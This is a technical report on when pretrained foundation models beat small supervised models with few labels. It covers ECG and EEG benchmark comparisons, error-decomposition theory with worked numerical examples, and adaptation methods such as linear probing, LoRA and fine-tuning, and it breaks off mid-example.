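# Pretrained foundation models versus small supervised models when labelled data are scarce: when pretraining wins and how to compare fairly

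## Two ways to build a model from few labelled examples

A foundation model is a model trained on a large, broad dataset and then adapted to many separate tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own and serves as a base for building task-specific models. The older method is to train a model for a single task on examples of that task. The usual argument for the newer method is that it needs fewer labelled examples, which matters in fields like medicine, where experts must spend time labelling each one. Whether this holds depends on the task, the number of examples, and how researchers set up the comparison.

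### A clinic with 300 heart recordings

Suppose a clinic wants software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms (ECGs). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard one has twelve channels and lasts ten seconds, which at 500 measurements per second per channel makes 60,000 numbers. The clinic has 300 recordings, and a cardiologist has marked whether each one shows atrial fibrillation. A recording together with the cardiologist's answer is a *labelled example*. Hospitals also have a great many unlabelled examples, which are recordings without that answer.

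The clinic can train a small neural network on its own labels. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, which start at random values. In *training*, a program feeds a recording through the network, measures how far the output is from the cardiologist's answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A model trained this way, starting from random weights and using only the target task's labels, is a *supervised baseline*. A common one in ECG research is S4, a network for long signals. It has 2.2 million parameters, which is small by current standards but still about 7,000 for each of the clinic's recordings.

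Alternatively, the clinic can start from a model already trained on ECGs. Such models usually come from *self-supervised pretraining*, which trains a network on unlabelled data with a target made from the data itself. In *Scaling ECG Foundation Models and Identifying a Threshold for Effective Representation Learning*, for instance, researchers hid 60% of each recording at random and trained a network to rebuild the original waveform. This requires no labelling because the hidden part is the target. The clinic then adapts the network to atrial fibrillation using its 300 labels. It can keep the pretrained weights fixed and train a simple classifier on the network's outputs, or it can continue training the weights, which is called fine-tuning.

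ECG foundation models vary widely in size. Of the eight that Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) tested in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, HuBERT-ECG has 97.2 million parameters and was pretrained on 9.1 million recordings, while ECG-CPC has only 3.8 million parameters, not many more than S4, and was pretrained on 10.7 million recordings. The pretraining isn't always self-supervised. ECGFounder, another of the eight, was pretrained on 10.7 million recordings with diagnostic labels. It still counts as a foundation model because broad training followed by adaptation defines the class.

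Whichever option the clinic takes, it cannot train on all 300 recordings. It might put 200 in a *training set*, from which the model learns, and 50 in a *validation set*, for decisions such as when to stop training or which version to keep. The last 50 form a *test set*, which it leaves untouched until the end. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of brain-wave recordings, follows this routine for every model. It gives all models identical splits, selects the version with the best validation score, and reports that version's test score. If the clinic chose between versions by their test scores, the winner's score would partly reflect luck with those 50 recordings. Recordings from the same patient should also stay in the same set, or the model can score well by recognising patients.

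Validation labels take as much of the cardiologist's time as training labels do, but some studies leave them out when they state how few labels a model needed. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) includes them in its label budgets.

### Accuracy and AUROC

*Accuracy* is the share of test recordings that the model classifies correctly. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. If 30 of the clinic's 300 recordings show atrial fibrillation, a program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. For the same reason, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks, reports a second measure as well as accuracy for a task in which 68% of the sentence pairs have the same answer.

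Medical studies mostly use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives each recording a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the clinic's test set holds 5 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 45 without, there are 225 ways to pair one of each, and an AUROC of 0.80 means the model ranks 180 of those pairs correctly. Each of the 5 positive recordings accounts for a fifth of the result, so a score from such a small test set can be unreliable.

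When a model predicts many conditions at once, researchers usually average the AUROCs over the conditions. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases, so the clinic would still have to choose the score that triggers an alert before using the model.

### What pretraining adds, and which model to use

A paper that introduces a foundation model normally shows it beating another model. Readers can take this result as the answer to either of two questions, and papers often don't distinguish between them.

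A *matched comparison* measures how much pretraining itself adds. Researchers train one architecture (the kinds, number and order of a network's layers) twice on the same labels, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. The difference in score is the *pretraining gain*.

The clinic instead needs to decide which model to use. This requires a *practical comparison* between the released foundation model and the best small model that anyone can build for the task, whatever its architecture.

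Al-Masud and colleagues ran enough models to answer both questions for ECGFounder, which has 33.8 million parameters. They fine-tuned the released model, trained the same architecture (Net1D) from random weights, and trained S4, a strong small model, for comparison. The table gives the AUROCs on three of their 26 tasks. The second column counts only recordings with at least one positive label.

| Task | Recordings | ECGFounder, pretrained | Same architecture, random start | S4, random start |
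|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists' ECG findings (Georgia dataset) | 10,286 | 0.920 | 0.884 | 0.903 |
| Cardiac discharge diagnoses | 114,355 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 0.780 |
| Clinical deterioration | 5,577 | 0.717 | 0.731 | 0.756 |

The task in the middle row is to predict, from a patient's first ECG in the emergency department, which of 158 heart-related diagnoses will be on the discharge record. Pretraining raised the score of ECGFounder's architecture by 0.021, but S4, with a fifteenth of the parameters and no pretraining, scored 0.012 higher than the pretrained ECGFounder. A paper that printed only the two ECGFounder columns could truthfully report that pretraining helps, but it would omit the comparison that matters for choosing a model.

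This happens because a matched comparison keeps the architecture the same, including its weaknesses. Net1D seems to be a mediocre design for this kind of signal (it typically ranked four or more places below S4), and on the discharge task pretraining only partly compensated for that. On the Georgia data pretraining more than compensated, and ECGFounder won both comparisons. On clinical deterioration ECGFounder lost both, although a gap of 0.014 on a task that small could be chance.

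Crediting pretraining when a foundation model wins a practical comparison is the opposite mistake, because the winner may simply have a better architecture. Released models differ in design, size and pretraining data at once, as Chen and colleagues point out, so ranking them doesn't show which difference mattered. To separate the effect of pretraining from overall performance, their benchmark uses one protocol that compares foundation models with strong supervised baselines and another that trains matching architectures from scratch.

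Many studies answer only one of the two questions. In *PACE-ECG*, Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network of 2.21 million parameters on 800,035 ECGs and used it to predict heart failure after a heart attack. On patients from an outside dataset in Boston, it reached an AUROC of 0.779, against 0.619 for the same architecture trained from scratch. But the from-scratch network was the study's only purely supervised model, so the results don't show how close a better-chosen small model would have come. Cavarra and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite exact, because they froze the pretrained network and trained only a small predictor on top of it, whereas they trained the whole from-scratch network on the labels.

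### How few is few?

Claims for foundation models often use the term "low-data", which means little without a number. In this report, the *low-data regime* is the range of training-set sizes in which more labels would still clearly improve the supervised baseline. This range differs from task to task, so its upper limit should always be given as a number of examples.

A percentage alone does not show how many labelled examples an experiment used. The largest task in GLUE has 393,000 training examples, so a researcher who keeps 2% of them still has almost 8,000, though they might reasonably describe this as very little data. Four of the nine GLUE tasks have fewer examples than that in total, and the smallest has 634. ECG datasets vary just as much in size. One per cent of CODE-15%, a Brazilian collection of 345,109 recordings, is 3,451 recordings, ten more than in all of CPSC-Extra, another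 common dataset.

So "1%" can mean different numbers of recordings within one table. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) reports results at 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels on several ECG datasets. For PTB-XL, which has about 21,800 recordings, 1% is at most 218 of them, and for CPSC2018 it is about 70. *CODE-II* also uses PTB-XL, but there "few-shot" means 5% and 10% of the training data, or up to roughly 1,100 and 2,200 recordings, which is more than the clinic has.

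It also matters whether a label budget counts recordings or people. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* uses budgets of 32 and 128 labelled windows per class, where a window is a short stretch of brain-wave recording. A two-class task then has 64 or 256 labelled windows, which may come from far fewer people. PTB, the smallest ECG dataset in the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues, has 549 recordings from 290 patients. Two ECGs from one patient are usually less useful for training than two from different patients. Class balance matters as well, since 300 recordings with 30 positives are harder to learn from than 300 split evenly.

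Results that seem to conflict can be consistent once you account for the number of labels. Al-Masud and colleagues trained models to predict heart-ultrasound findings from ECGs, using subsets of different sizes, and fitted learning curves of error against the number of labels. By those curves, ECGFounder needs about 510 labelled recordings to match S4 trained on 1,000. On the full dataset of tens of thousands of recordings, the two are level (0.817 and 0.819). Utseth, Vedal and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Foundation Models for Medical Images*, found a similar pattern in models trained to recognise the viewing angle of heart-ultrasound images. Foundation models were ahead while labels were limited, but a smaller, faster task-specific network was competitive once there were enough typical cases.

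There is little evidence at the clinic's scale. The closest dataset is PTB, where the eight fine-tuned foundation models scored from 0.612 to 0.725 and S4 scored 0.654, so the choice of foundation model mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) reused the benchmark but left out PTB because it was so small.

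### Where the question came from

The expectation that pretraining will win comes from language research published in 2018. In January, Howard and Ruder (2018) reported in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that a pretrained model fine-tuned on 100 labelled film reviews matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they also gave it 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews. In October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google published *BERT*. They hid 15% of the words in a corpus of 3.3 billion, trained a network to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it with one extra output layer for each task. On the GLUE task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only 2,500 training examples, the larger BERT reached 70.1% accuracy. The best result before that year's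 pretrained models was 61.7%, and OpenAI's GPT, also pretrained, reached 56.0%. In this practical comparison, BERT beat every earlier system on every task in the GLUE results table.

Bommasani and colleagues describe how, within about a year, pretraining went from a subfield of language research to the basis for the rest of the field. Researchers then applied the same approach to images, speech, proteins, molecules and tables, and many assumed that it would replace task-specific training there too. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested this assumption in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting and found that it did not hold. It had gone unchecked partly because many papers on new foundation models compared them only with other foundation models. Papers also defended the models as useful when labels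 are scarce but tested them mostly on full datasets, so the claim that matters most to the clinic often went untested.

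## Why pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed

We can expect pretraining to save labels for a simple statistical reason, which also explains when the saving should shrink or disappear. The reasoning starts from two ways a trained model can go wrong.

### Too few labels, or the wrong features

If the clinic trains a network from scratch on its 200 training recordings, some of the network's mistakes on new patients will come from the small sample. For example, if several patients with atrial fibrillation happened to have a loose electrode, the network will partly learn to associate electrode noise with the diagnosis. Another 200 patients would have produced a different network with different mistakes. Statisticians call the error that comes from the limited sample *estimation error*. It grows with the number of quantities that training must estimate from the labels, and it falls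 as labels are added.

Now suppose the clinic freezes a pretrained network and trains only a *linear probe*, a linear classifier on the network's outputs, or *features*. If the network turns each recording into 10 features, the probe has about 10 weights to estimate, so its estimation error is small. But atrial fibrillation shows up largely in the irregular spacing of heartbeats. If the features describe only the shape of each beat, the probe will keep missing cases however many labels it gets. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, define this *approximation error* as the gap between the best linear predictor on the features, given unlimited labels, and the best predictor of any kind on the raw input.

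A probe therefore adds some approximation error but greatly reduces estimation error. Whether this lowers the total error depends on the number of labels.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) divides the error more finely, into four measurable parts. The first is the error on the training data after training the network and the probe together on labels, which is the lowest error this combination can reach. The second, the *usability error*, is the increase in that error when the self-supervised network replaces this one and only the probe is trained. It arises because the features lack information or hold it in a form a linear classifier can't use. The other two parts come from the limited number of labels for the probe and the limited amount of data for pretraining.

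### A worked example with 100 measurements

The trade can be calculated exactly in a linear problem. Each case has d independent measurements drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and n cases are labelled. The quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the measurements plus Gaussian noise of variance s.

Training from scratch means estimating all d weights by least squares, that is, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the labelled cases. The *excess error* is the average squared error on new cases minus s, since no model can predict the noise. Because the measurements are independent and have variance 1, the excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the d weights. For Gaussian measurements, each weight contributes s/(n − d − 1) on average, so the total is:

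Excess error from scratch = s·d / (n − d − 1)

The probe instead sees k pretrained features, which carry all of the signal except a part with variance b. The missing part is independent of the features, so during training it acts as additional noise and raises the noise variance from s to s + b. It also adds b to the error on every new case. This gives:

Excess error of the probe = b + (s + b)·k / (n − k − 1)

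Here b is the approximation error and the rest is estimation error. Both formulas follow from a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which gives the exact error of least squares on any subset of Gaussian measurements.

The table shows the excess errors for d = 100, k = 10 and s = 1.

| Labels | From scratch | Probe, b = 0 | Probe, b = 0.05 | Probe, b = 0.2 |
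|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.04 | 0.072 | 0.126 | 0.286 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.263 |
| 551 | 0.222 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.212 |
| 1,901 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.206 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.201 |

With 200 labels and b = 0.05, the probe's error is 0.11 and the baseline's is 1.01. But the probe's error can't fall below 0.05, and the baseline's keeps falling towards zero. The number of labels at which the baseline catches up is the *crossover point*. Setting the two formulas equal and solving for n gives:

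Crossover point = d + 1 + s·(d − k) / b

The crossover comes at 1,901 labels if b = 0.05 and at 551 if b = 0.2. If b = 0, the baseline never catches up, although the gap becomes too small to matter. Noisier labels also delay the crossover. When b = 0.05, doubling s from 1 to 2 moves it from 1,901 labels to 3,701.

The share of labels that pretraining saves also depends on how many labels the baseline was trained on. With b = 0.05, the probe needs 48 labels to match a baseline trained on 400, about an eighth as many, and 183 to match one trained on 1,000, nearly a fifth as many.

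The formula for training from scratch requires n > d + 1, and the baseline's excess error becomes very large near that limit. It is 11.1 with 110 labels and infinite with 101. Below about 100 labels, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. If least squares picks the smallest such weights, the error is finite but still large. For example, if the whole signal has variance 1 and there are 50 labels, the theorem of Belkin and colleagues gives an excess error of 1.52, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the measurements and always predicts the average.

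So plain least squares is a weak baseline when labels are scarce. A fairer one is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on large weights. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) counts transfer as harmful whenever it does worse than optimally tuned ridge regression, which is the best possible method without transfer if the inputs and the true weights are both Gaussian and spread evenly in all directions. Against that baseline, the probe's lead at 200 labels would be smaller and the crossover would come no later. Ridge regression relies on knowing roughly how large the true weights are, though. For Gaussian inputs, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) proves that no method has a lower worst-case error than least squares without further assumptions about the problem.

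### Where the good features come from

The worked example starts with 10 good features, but pretraining has to find them, and sometimes it can't. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which the inputs are independent Gaussian measurements and the task depends on some unknown combinations of them. No number of unlabelled inputs can then show which combinations matter. The worked example has this kind of input, so unlabelled data would not have helped there. Any guarantee for pretraining therefore needs an assumption that connects the pretraining data to the task.

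Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, make the connection through related tasks that have labels of their own. There are T source tasks with n₁ labelled cases each, and a target task with only n₂. Every task depends on the same k combinations of the d inputs but weights them differently. The learner fits the combinations on all source tasks at once, freezes them, and estimates k weights from the target labels. Du and colleagues prove that the excess error is then at most on the order of

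d·k / (n₁·T) + k / n₂

whereas learning the target task alone gives d/n₂. The first term is the cost of finding the combinations, and all the source data help to pay it. Take d = 100, k = 10, 20 source tasks with 5,000 cases each, and 200 target labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, against 0.5 without the source tasks.

Besides shared combinations, the proof requires that the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary, and that the source tasks be diverse enough to reveal all k combinations. If every source task used the same combination, the other nine would stay unknown. The theorem covers labelled pretraining, so it fits ECGFounder, which learned from diagnostic labels, better than a model that learned to fill in hidden stretches of waveform.

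Lee and colleagues study that self-supervised case by splitting each input into two parts and pretraining a network to predict one from the other. In their example, the eventual task is to sort photographs into desert, forest and sea, and the network learns to predict a photograph's colours from the rest of the image. They assume that the two parts are independent once you know the class, so if you know that a picture shows a forest, you can learn nothing more about its colours from its black-and-white version.

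Suppose a black-and-white picture is 70% likely to show a forest, 20% the sea and 10% a desert. If colours are independent of the black-and-white picture within each class, the best prediction of the picture's colours is a mixture of typical forest, sea and desert colours in those proportions. A linear probe can recover the proportions from this mixture, provided no class's typical colours are themselves a mixture of the others'. The output of a network trained to predict colours therefore contains the class probabilities, even though the network was trained without labels. The probe then needs a number of labels on the order of k, the number of classes, regardless of the network's complexity.

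Lee and colleagues admit that exact independence is rare, so they also prove a version in which it holds only approximately. With n₂ labels, the error is at most on the order of

σ²·d₂ / n₂ + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²) / β²

Here σ² is the label noise and d₂ is the size of the part the network predicts. The quantity ε_CI measures how far the data depart from independence, ε_pre measures how imperfectly the network learned its pretraining task, and β is larger when the predicted part is more closely tied to the classes. More labels shrink only the first term. The second corresponds to b in the worked example.

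They also tested the idea on real photographs without enforcing the independence assumption. They trained a network on American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 to fill in the face from the surrounding part of the picture, then fitted a linear model on its output to predict the year. This gave smaller errors than ResNet18, a standard image network with a similar number of parameters, trained directly on the labels. This is only one dataset, but the result suggests the benefit doesn't depend on exact independence.

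Ge and colleagues bound the excess error of pretraining with m unlabelled and n labelled examples by roughly √(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n), where C_Φ measures the complexity of the models considered in pretraining and C_Ψ that of the predictor on top. The usual bound for supervised learning is √(C/n), where C is the complexity of the two combined. The pretraining bound is smaller when unlabelled data are plentiful and the combined model is much more complex than the predictor alone. The theorem assumes that a model that closely reproduces the distribution of the unlabelled inputs has also learned the right representation, up to changes that the predictor can undo.

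This has been proved for some simple kinds of data. If a small number r of hidden factors drive d measurements and also determine the label, the error is on the order of d/m + r/n, compared with d/n for ordinary regression. For data in K clusters, the bound is √(dK/m) + √(K/n), compared with √(dK/n). But the cluster proof requires the centres to be at least 100·√(d·log K) standard deviations apart, which is about 1,500 for 100 measurements and 10 clusters. The constant is probably an artefact of the proof, but real classes are nowhere near that far apart.

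Most of these theorems compare two upper bounds on the error, which does not prove that pretraining does better, because the supervised baseline may do much better than its bound. In their survey *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) say that the theory of foundation models still needs lower bounds on the error.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate the error exactly for a simple version of pretraining. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the unlabelled data vary most, then fits a linear regression on those directions to the labelled data. When unlabelled data are abundant and labels scarce, keeping as few directions as possible works best. With little unlabelled data, it is safer to keep more, presumably because PCA can't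 yet identify the important ones. They also calculate how much unlabelled data it takes to replace one label, and find conditions in which adding an unlabelled example reduces the error more than adding a labelled one.

Their formula includes a source of error that is absent from the worked example. If a discarded direction is correlated with a retained one, the regression weights include part of the discarded direction's signal, which distorts them.

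### When pretraining learns the wrong thing

Esser and colleagues give a small example in which pretraining fails completely. Each case has two measurements. The first has mean −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with variance 1 within each class. The second has the same mean in both classes and variance 3. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A linear autoencoder that must compress each case to a single number keeps the second measurement, because its variance of 3 exceeds the first measurement's total variance of 2. This discards the only measurement that separates the classes. A probe trained on the autoencoder's output stays at 50% accuracy however many labels it uses, whereas a threshold on the first measurement reaches 84%.

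Another experiment used only 15 labels. The points lie on two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, one for each class. A method first learns to represent each point by two numbers, using between 10 and 1,000 unlabelled points, and a linear classifier then learns from the 15 labelled ones. A supervised classifier trained on the 15 labelled points alone was about 70% accurate. Adding unlabelled points did not improve the representations from kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA, but it did improve those from VICReg. VICReg makes two versions of each point and trains the representation to be similar for both, while preventing it from becoming the same for all points. With 1,000 unlabelled points, its representation almost separated the classes.

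The result depends heavily on how the two versions are made. In one variant, Esser and colleagues blanked out each coordinate with probability one half. In the other, they rotated the point within its disc, and accuracy started level with kernel PCA and then rose sharply as they added unlabelled points. But rotating a point within its disc requires knowing which disc it is on, and therefore its class, so this result partly reflects label information used in pretraining. Esser and colleagues call this variant hypothetical. The variant with blanked-out coordinates is better evidence, though only for a toy problem.

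Similar choices arise with real images. A cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a cropped medical scan may no longer show the tumour, so a network trained to treat the scan and its crop alike learns to ignore the tumour. For simple (kernel) models, Esser and colleagues report a proof that some way of altering the inputs will teach almost any desired representation, but you need to know that representation already to work out how to alter the inputs.

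Every pretraining task builds in an assumption, such as "cropping doesn't change the meaning". *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) says that how well pretraining matches a target task depends on three conditions. The model must be able to learn the assumption, the assumption must be true of the data, and it must cover enough of what the target task needs. The paper proposes ways to estimate, before any training on the target task, how well these conditions are met, which could spare a team like the clinic's some failed attempts.

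### What to expect as labels accumulate

If the worked example is representative, pretraining should help most when labels are fewest, and its advantage should shrink as labels are added. If the pretrained features miss part of the signal, a model trained from scratch should eventually perform better, and the more signal the features miss, the fewer labels it should need to do so.

*Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) reports on models that predict the energy of molecular structures. The researchers pretrained on 174,000 structures with labels from density functional theory, an approximation that takes relatively little computation, and then fine-tuned on coupled-cluster labels, which are more accurate but take more computation. Compared with training on coupled-cluster labels alone, this reduced the error by 92% with 1,000 such labels and by 70%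 with 100,000. The advantage probably remained large because the two kinds of label are so similar.

*Effective Graph Neural Representation of Chain Architectures of Block Copolymers* (2026) tests models that predict a physical property of polymer chains from the arrangement of their blocks. The pretrained models had lower errors than models trained from scratch at every reduced number of labels. With all 80,000 labels, however, training from scratch had an average error of 0.18%, against 0.27% and 0.29% for two ways of fine-tuning the pretrained model. All three errors are small, so this reversal would matter only to someone who needs to reduce the error by about 0.1 percentage points.

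Some published comparisons go the other way and show gains that grow with more labels, which the simple theory can't explain.

### What the theorems leave out

Nearly all of these results are for a frozen pretrained network. Full fine-tuning lets the network learn features that pretraining missed, so its error need not level off at b. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be needed to remove the remaining error once there are enough labels, but leave the question to future work. The polymer models' learning curves crossed even when the whole network was fine-tuned, whereas on this view they should only have met, so starting from pretrained weights can evidently be a lasting disadvantage. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, come closer to current practice by modelling methods that train only part of a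 network or small additions to it. They prove that a better pretrained model lowers the number of labels the target task requires.

The theorems also mostly assume that training finds the best-fitting weights, but real networks learn by many small adjustments and may end up with worse ones. Pretraining can help with this too. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) reviews earlier experiments, from a time when better starting weights had made pretraining unnecessary for top results, and concludes that pretraining still made networks easier to train and improved their predictions on new data. In the polymer study, the fine-tuned model reached a low training error within a few passes through the data, while the randomly initialised one took longer. Faster training saves computing time, but it can look like a saving in labels if researchers stop training the baseline too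 early.

The most important omission for the clinic is the small network whose design already suits the data. The gain in Ge and colleagues' bound depends on the supervised model being much more complex than the predictor on top of the pretrained features, but a designer who knows the problem can simplify the supervised model without pretraining. Belkin and colleagues consider a case with 40 labels and 100 measurements, a few of them far more important than the rest. By their formula, least squares on all 100 measurements has a test error of 0.667. Someone who knew the order of importance and kept only the top 14 would get 0.119.

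The same thing happens in the worked example if the baseline's designer can rule out 80 of the 100 measurements in advance and the remaining 20 still contain the whole signal. With 200 labels, the baseline's excess error falls from 1.01 to 0.11, about the same as the probe's with b = 0.05, and the crossover point moves from 1,901 labels to 221. S4, the network for long signals that beat ECGFounder at predicting discharge diagnoses, may perform well partly because of this kind of built-in knowledge.

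## How a pretrained model is adapted to a small labelled dataset

In the worked example, the clinic trained a linear model on frozen features. It could also use its labels in other ways, which differ mainly in how many numbers training can change. We can compare them on a *transformer*, the architecture of BERT and most foundation models. A transformer cuts its input into short pieces called *tokens* and represents each token by a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists, mixing in information from the other tokens. With 12 layers and 768 numbers per list, a common size, the layers' weight matrices hold about 85 million numbers.

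| Method | What training changes | Numbers trained for two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear probe | A linear classifier | 769 |
| Attention probe | A linear classifier and one query vector | 1,537 |
| LoRA (rank 8, two matrices per layer) | Small updates to 24 matrices, and a classifier | 295,681 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | About 85 million |

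These are trained numbers only, since every method still has to store and run the whole network.

### Linear probing

Linear probing means running each labelled recording through the frozen network once, averaging its token lists into a single list of 768 features, and fitting a linear classifier to those features. With two classes, the classifier has 769 parameters (one weight per feature and one constant) and takes seconds to fit.

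A probe is small, but its 769 parameters still outnumber the clinic's 200 training recordings. By the formula from the worked example, ordinary least squares on 768 features needs about 2,300 labels before its excess error falls to half the noise variance, even if the features contain all the information needed to predict the label. Probes work with fewer labels because real features overlap substantially and because a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, limits overfitting. A probe without a well-chosen penalty can therefore make a good pretrained model appear worse than it is.

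More labels won't help a linear probe if the pretrained features are the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 EEG foundation models on 13 datasets in *EEG-FM-Compass* and concluded that linear probing is often insufficient. BENDR was an extreme case among the five EEG models that Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared in *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*. With BENDR frozen, accuracy on the four-class tasks stayed at chance, about 25%. Fine-tuning raised BENDR's accuracy by 17 points on average.

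Researchers can also train more than the classifier in a "frozen" evaluation. EEG caps differ in their number of electrodes, so researchers often add a small trained layer that converts one layout into another. Converting 64 electrodes into the 22 channels that the Neuro-GPT model expects adds 1,408 weights, nearly twice the classifier's 769. Kokate and colleagues recommend a fixed conversion for comparing frozen models, because otherwise the results partly reflect the added layers.

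### Probing with a small attention layer

Averaging the tokens can hide a brief event. Suppose a recording has 50 tokens, and one feature equals 1 in the token that contains an abnormal beat and 0 in the others. The feature's average is 0.02, which noise can easily mask.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The probe learns a *query*, a list of 768 numbers, and takes its dot product with each token's list to get a score. Each token's weight is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values over all tokens, so the weights add up to 1. If the abnormal token scores 5 and the others score 0, the abnormal token gets a weight of 0.75, and the feature's weighted average is also 0.75. The simplest version trains 768 numbers for the query and 769 for the classifier. Some versions also train three 768×768 matrices, which add about 1.8 million numbers,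 so attention probes can differ greatly in how many numbers they train.

Al-Masud and colleagues used a one-query attention head for what they call frozen evaluation and also ran linear probes. The choice made little difference for most of their ECG models, but ECG-CPC's AUROC on the full set of 71 PTB-XL labels was 0.904 with a linear probe and 0.931 with the attention head. The researchers suggest this is because ECG-CPC's pretraining worked on individual tokens and didn't train it to produce a useful summary of the whole recording. An attention probe can't recover information that the network has discarded, and with very few labels the query may learn to weight the wrong tokens.

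### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the inner layers in a restricted way. For a 768×768 weight matrix, it leaves the 589,824 original entries fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 768×8 and one 8×768. Training changes only the 12,288 entries of the thin matrices, about 2% as many as in the original matrix. The product has the same shape as the original matrix but can respond to only 8 independent directions in its input, a number called the *rank*. One of the thin matrices usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network.

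People normally apply LoRA to several matrices per layer. Applying it to two matrices in each of 12 layers gives 294,912 trained numbers, or almost 1,500 for each of the clinic's training recordings. LoRA's small size therefore doesn't prevent overfitting by itself, and much depends on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and on when training stops. LoRA will probably need more labels than a probe to work well, if only because it has more settings to choose. It underfits when the task needs a bigger change than the chosen rank allows.

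*VeFA* (2025) argues against adapting weights because changing them can add directions to a layer's output that the pretrained layer didn't have. With limited data, this risks losing what the model learned in pretraining. The paper proposes adjusting the features instead of the weights.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning replaces the network's output layer with a new one, called the *head*, and then trains all the weights. In the example, that means training 425,000 weights for each of the clinic's training recordings. Despite this ratio, fine-tuning works with few labels because training starts from good weights and usually doesn't move them far. Howard and Ruder's fine-tuned model, for instance, did well with only 100 labelled film reviews.

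Chen and colleagues pretrained an EEG model, REVE-base, on six amounts of data, from 600 to 30,000 hours, and measured how much fine-tuning changed each version. With more pretraining data, fine-tuning changed the weights less but the final outputs more. The early layers behaved almost the same before and after fine-tuning, and most of the change was in the middle and final layers.

This freedom also lets fine-tuning recover signal that the pretrained features miss, so it can beat any probe. Njaradi and colleagues still expect their theory of frozen networks to approximate fine-tuning fairly well when the new head starts with small weights, because most of the adaptation then happens in the head.

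### Labelled examples in the prompt

A model that accepts text can also use labelled examples without further training. The user writes a *prompt*, the model's input, containing a few labelled reviews followed by a new review, and the model outputs a label for the new one. One example per class can be enough to show what the task is.

The results can depend on which examples the user picks, their order and the wording around them. Choosing these settings properly takes validation labels. The examples must also fit in the model's input. A hundred short reviews fit easily, but each of the clinic's recordings has 60,000 numbers, so 200 of them would take 12 million tokens at one token per number. Some models that handle both images and text also stop improving after a certain number of examples. Certain models for tables, however, are built to read a whole training set as input. The ECG models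 in Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark output features, so the clinic couldn't prompt them.

### Why fine-tuning can damage good features

Training more of the network can reduce accuracy on out-of-distribution data, even with care to avoid overfitting. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that this can happen even when the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the training labels contain no noise.

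A numerical example illustrates their argument. Each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, a·x₁ + c·x₂ with a = 1 and c = 1. The head multiplies this feature by a number h, so the correct h is 1. But x₂ is 0 in every labelled case.

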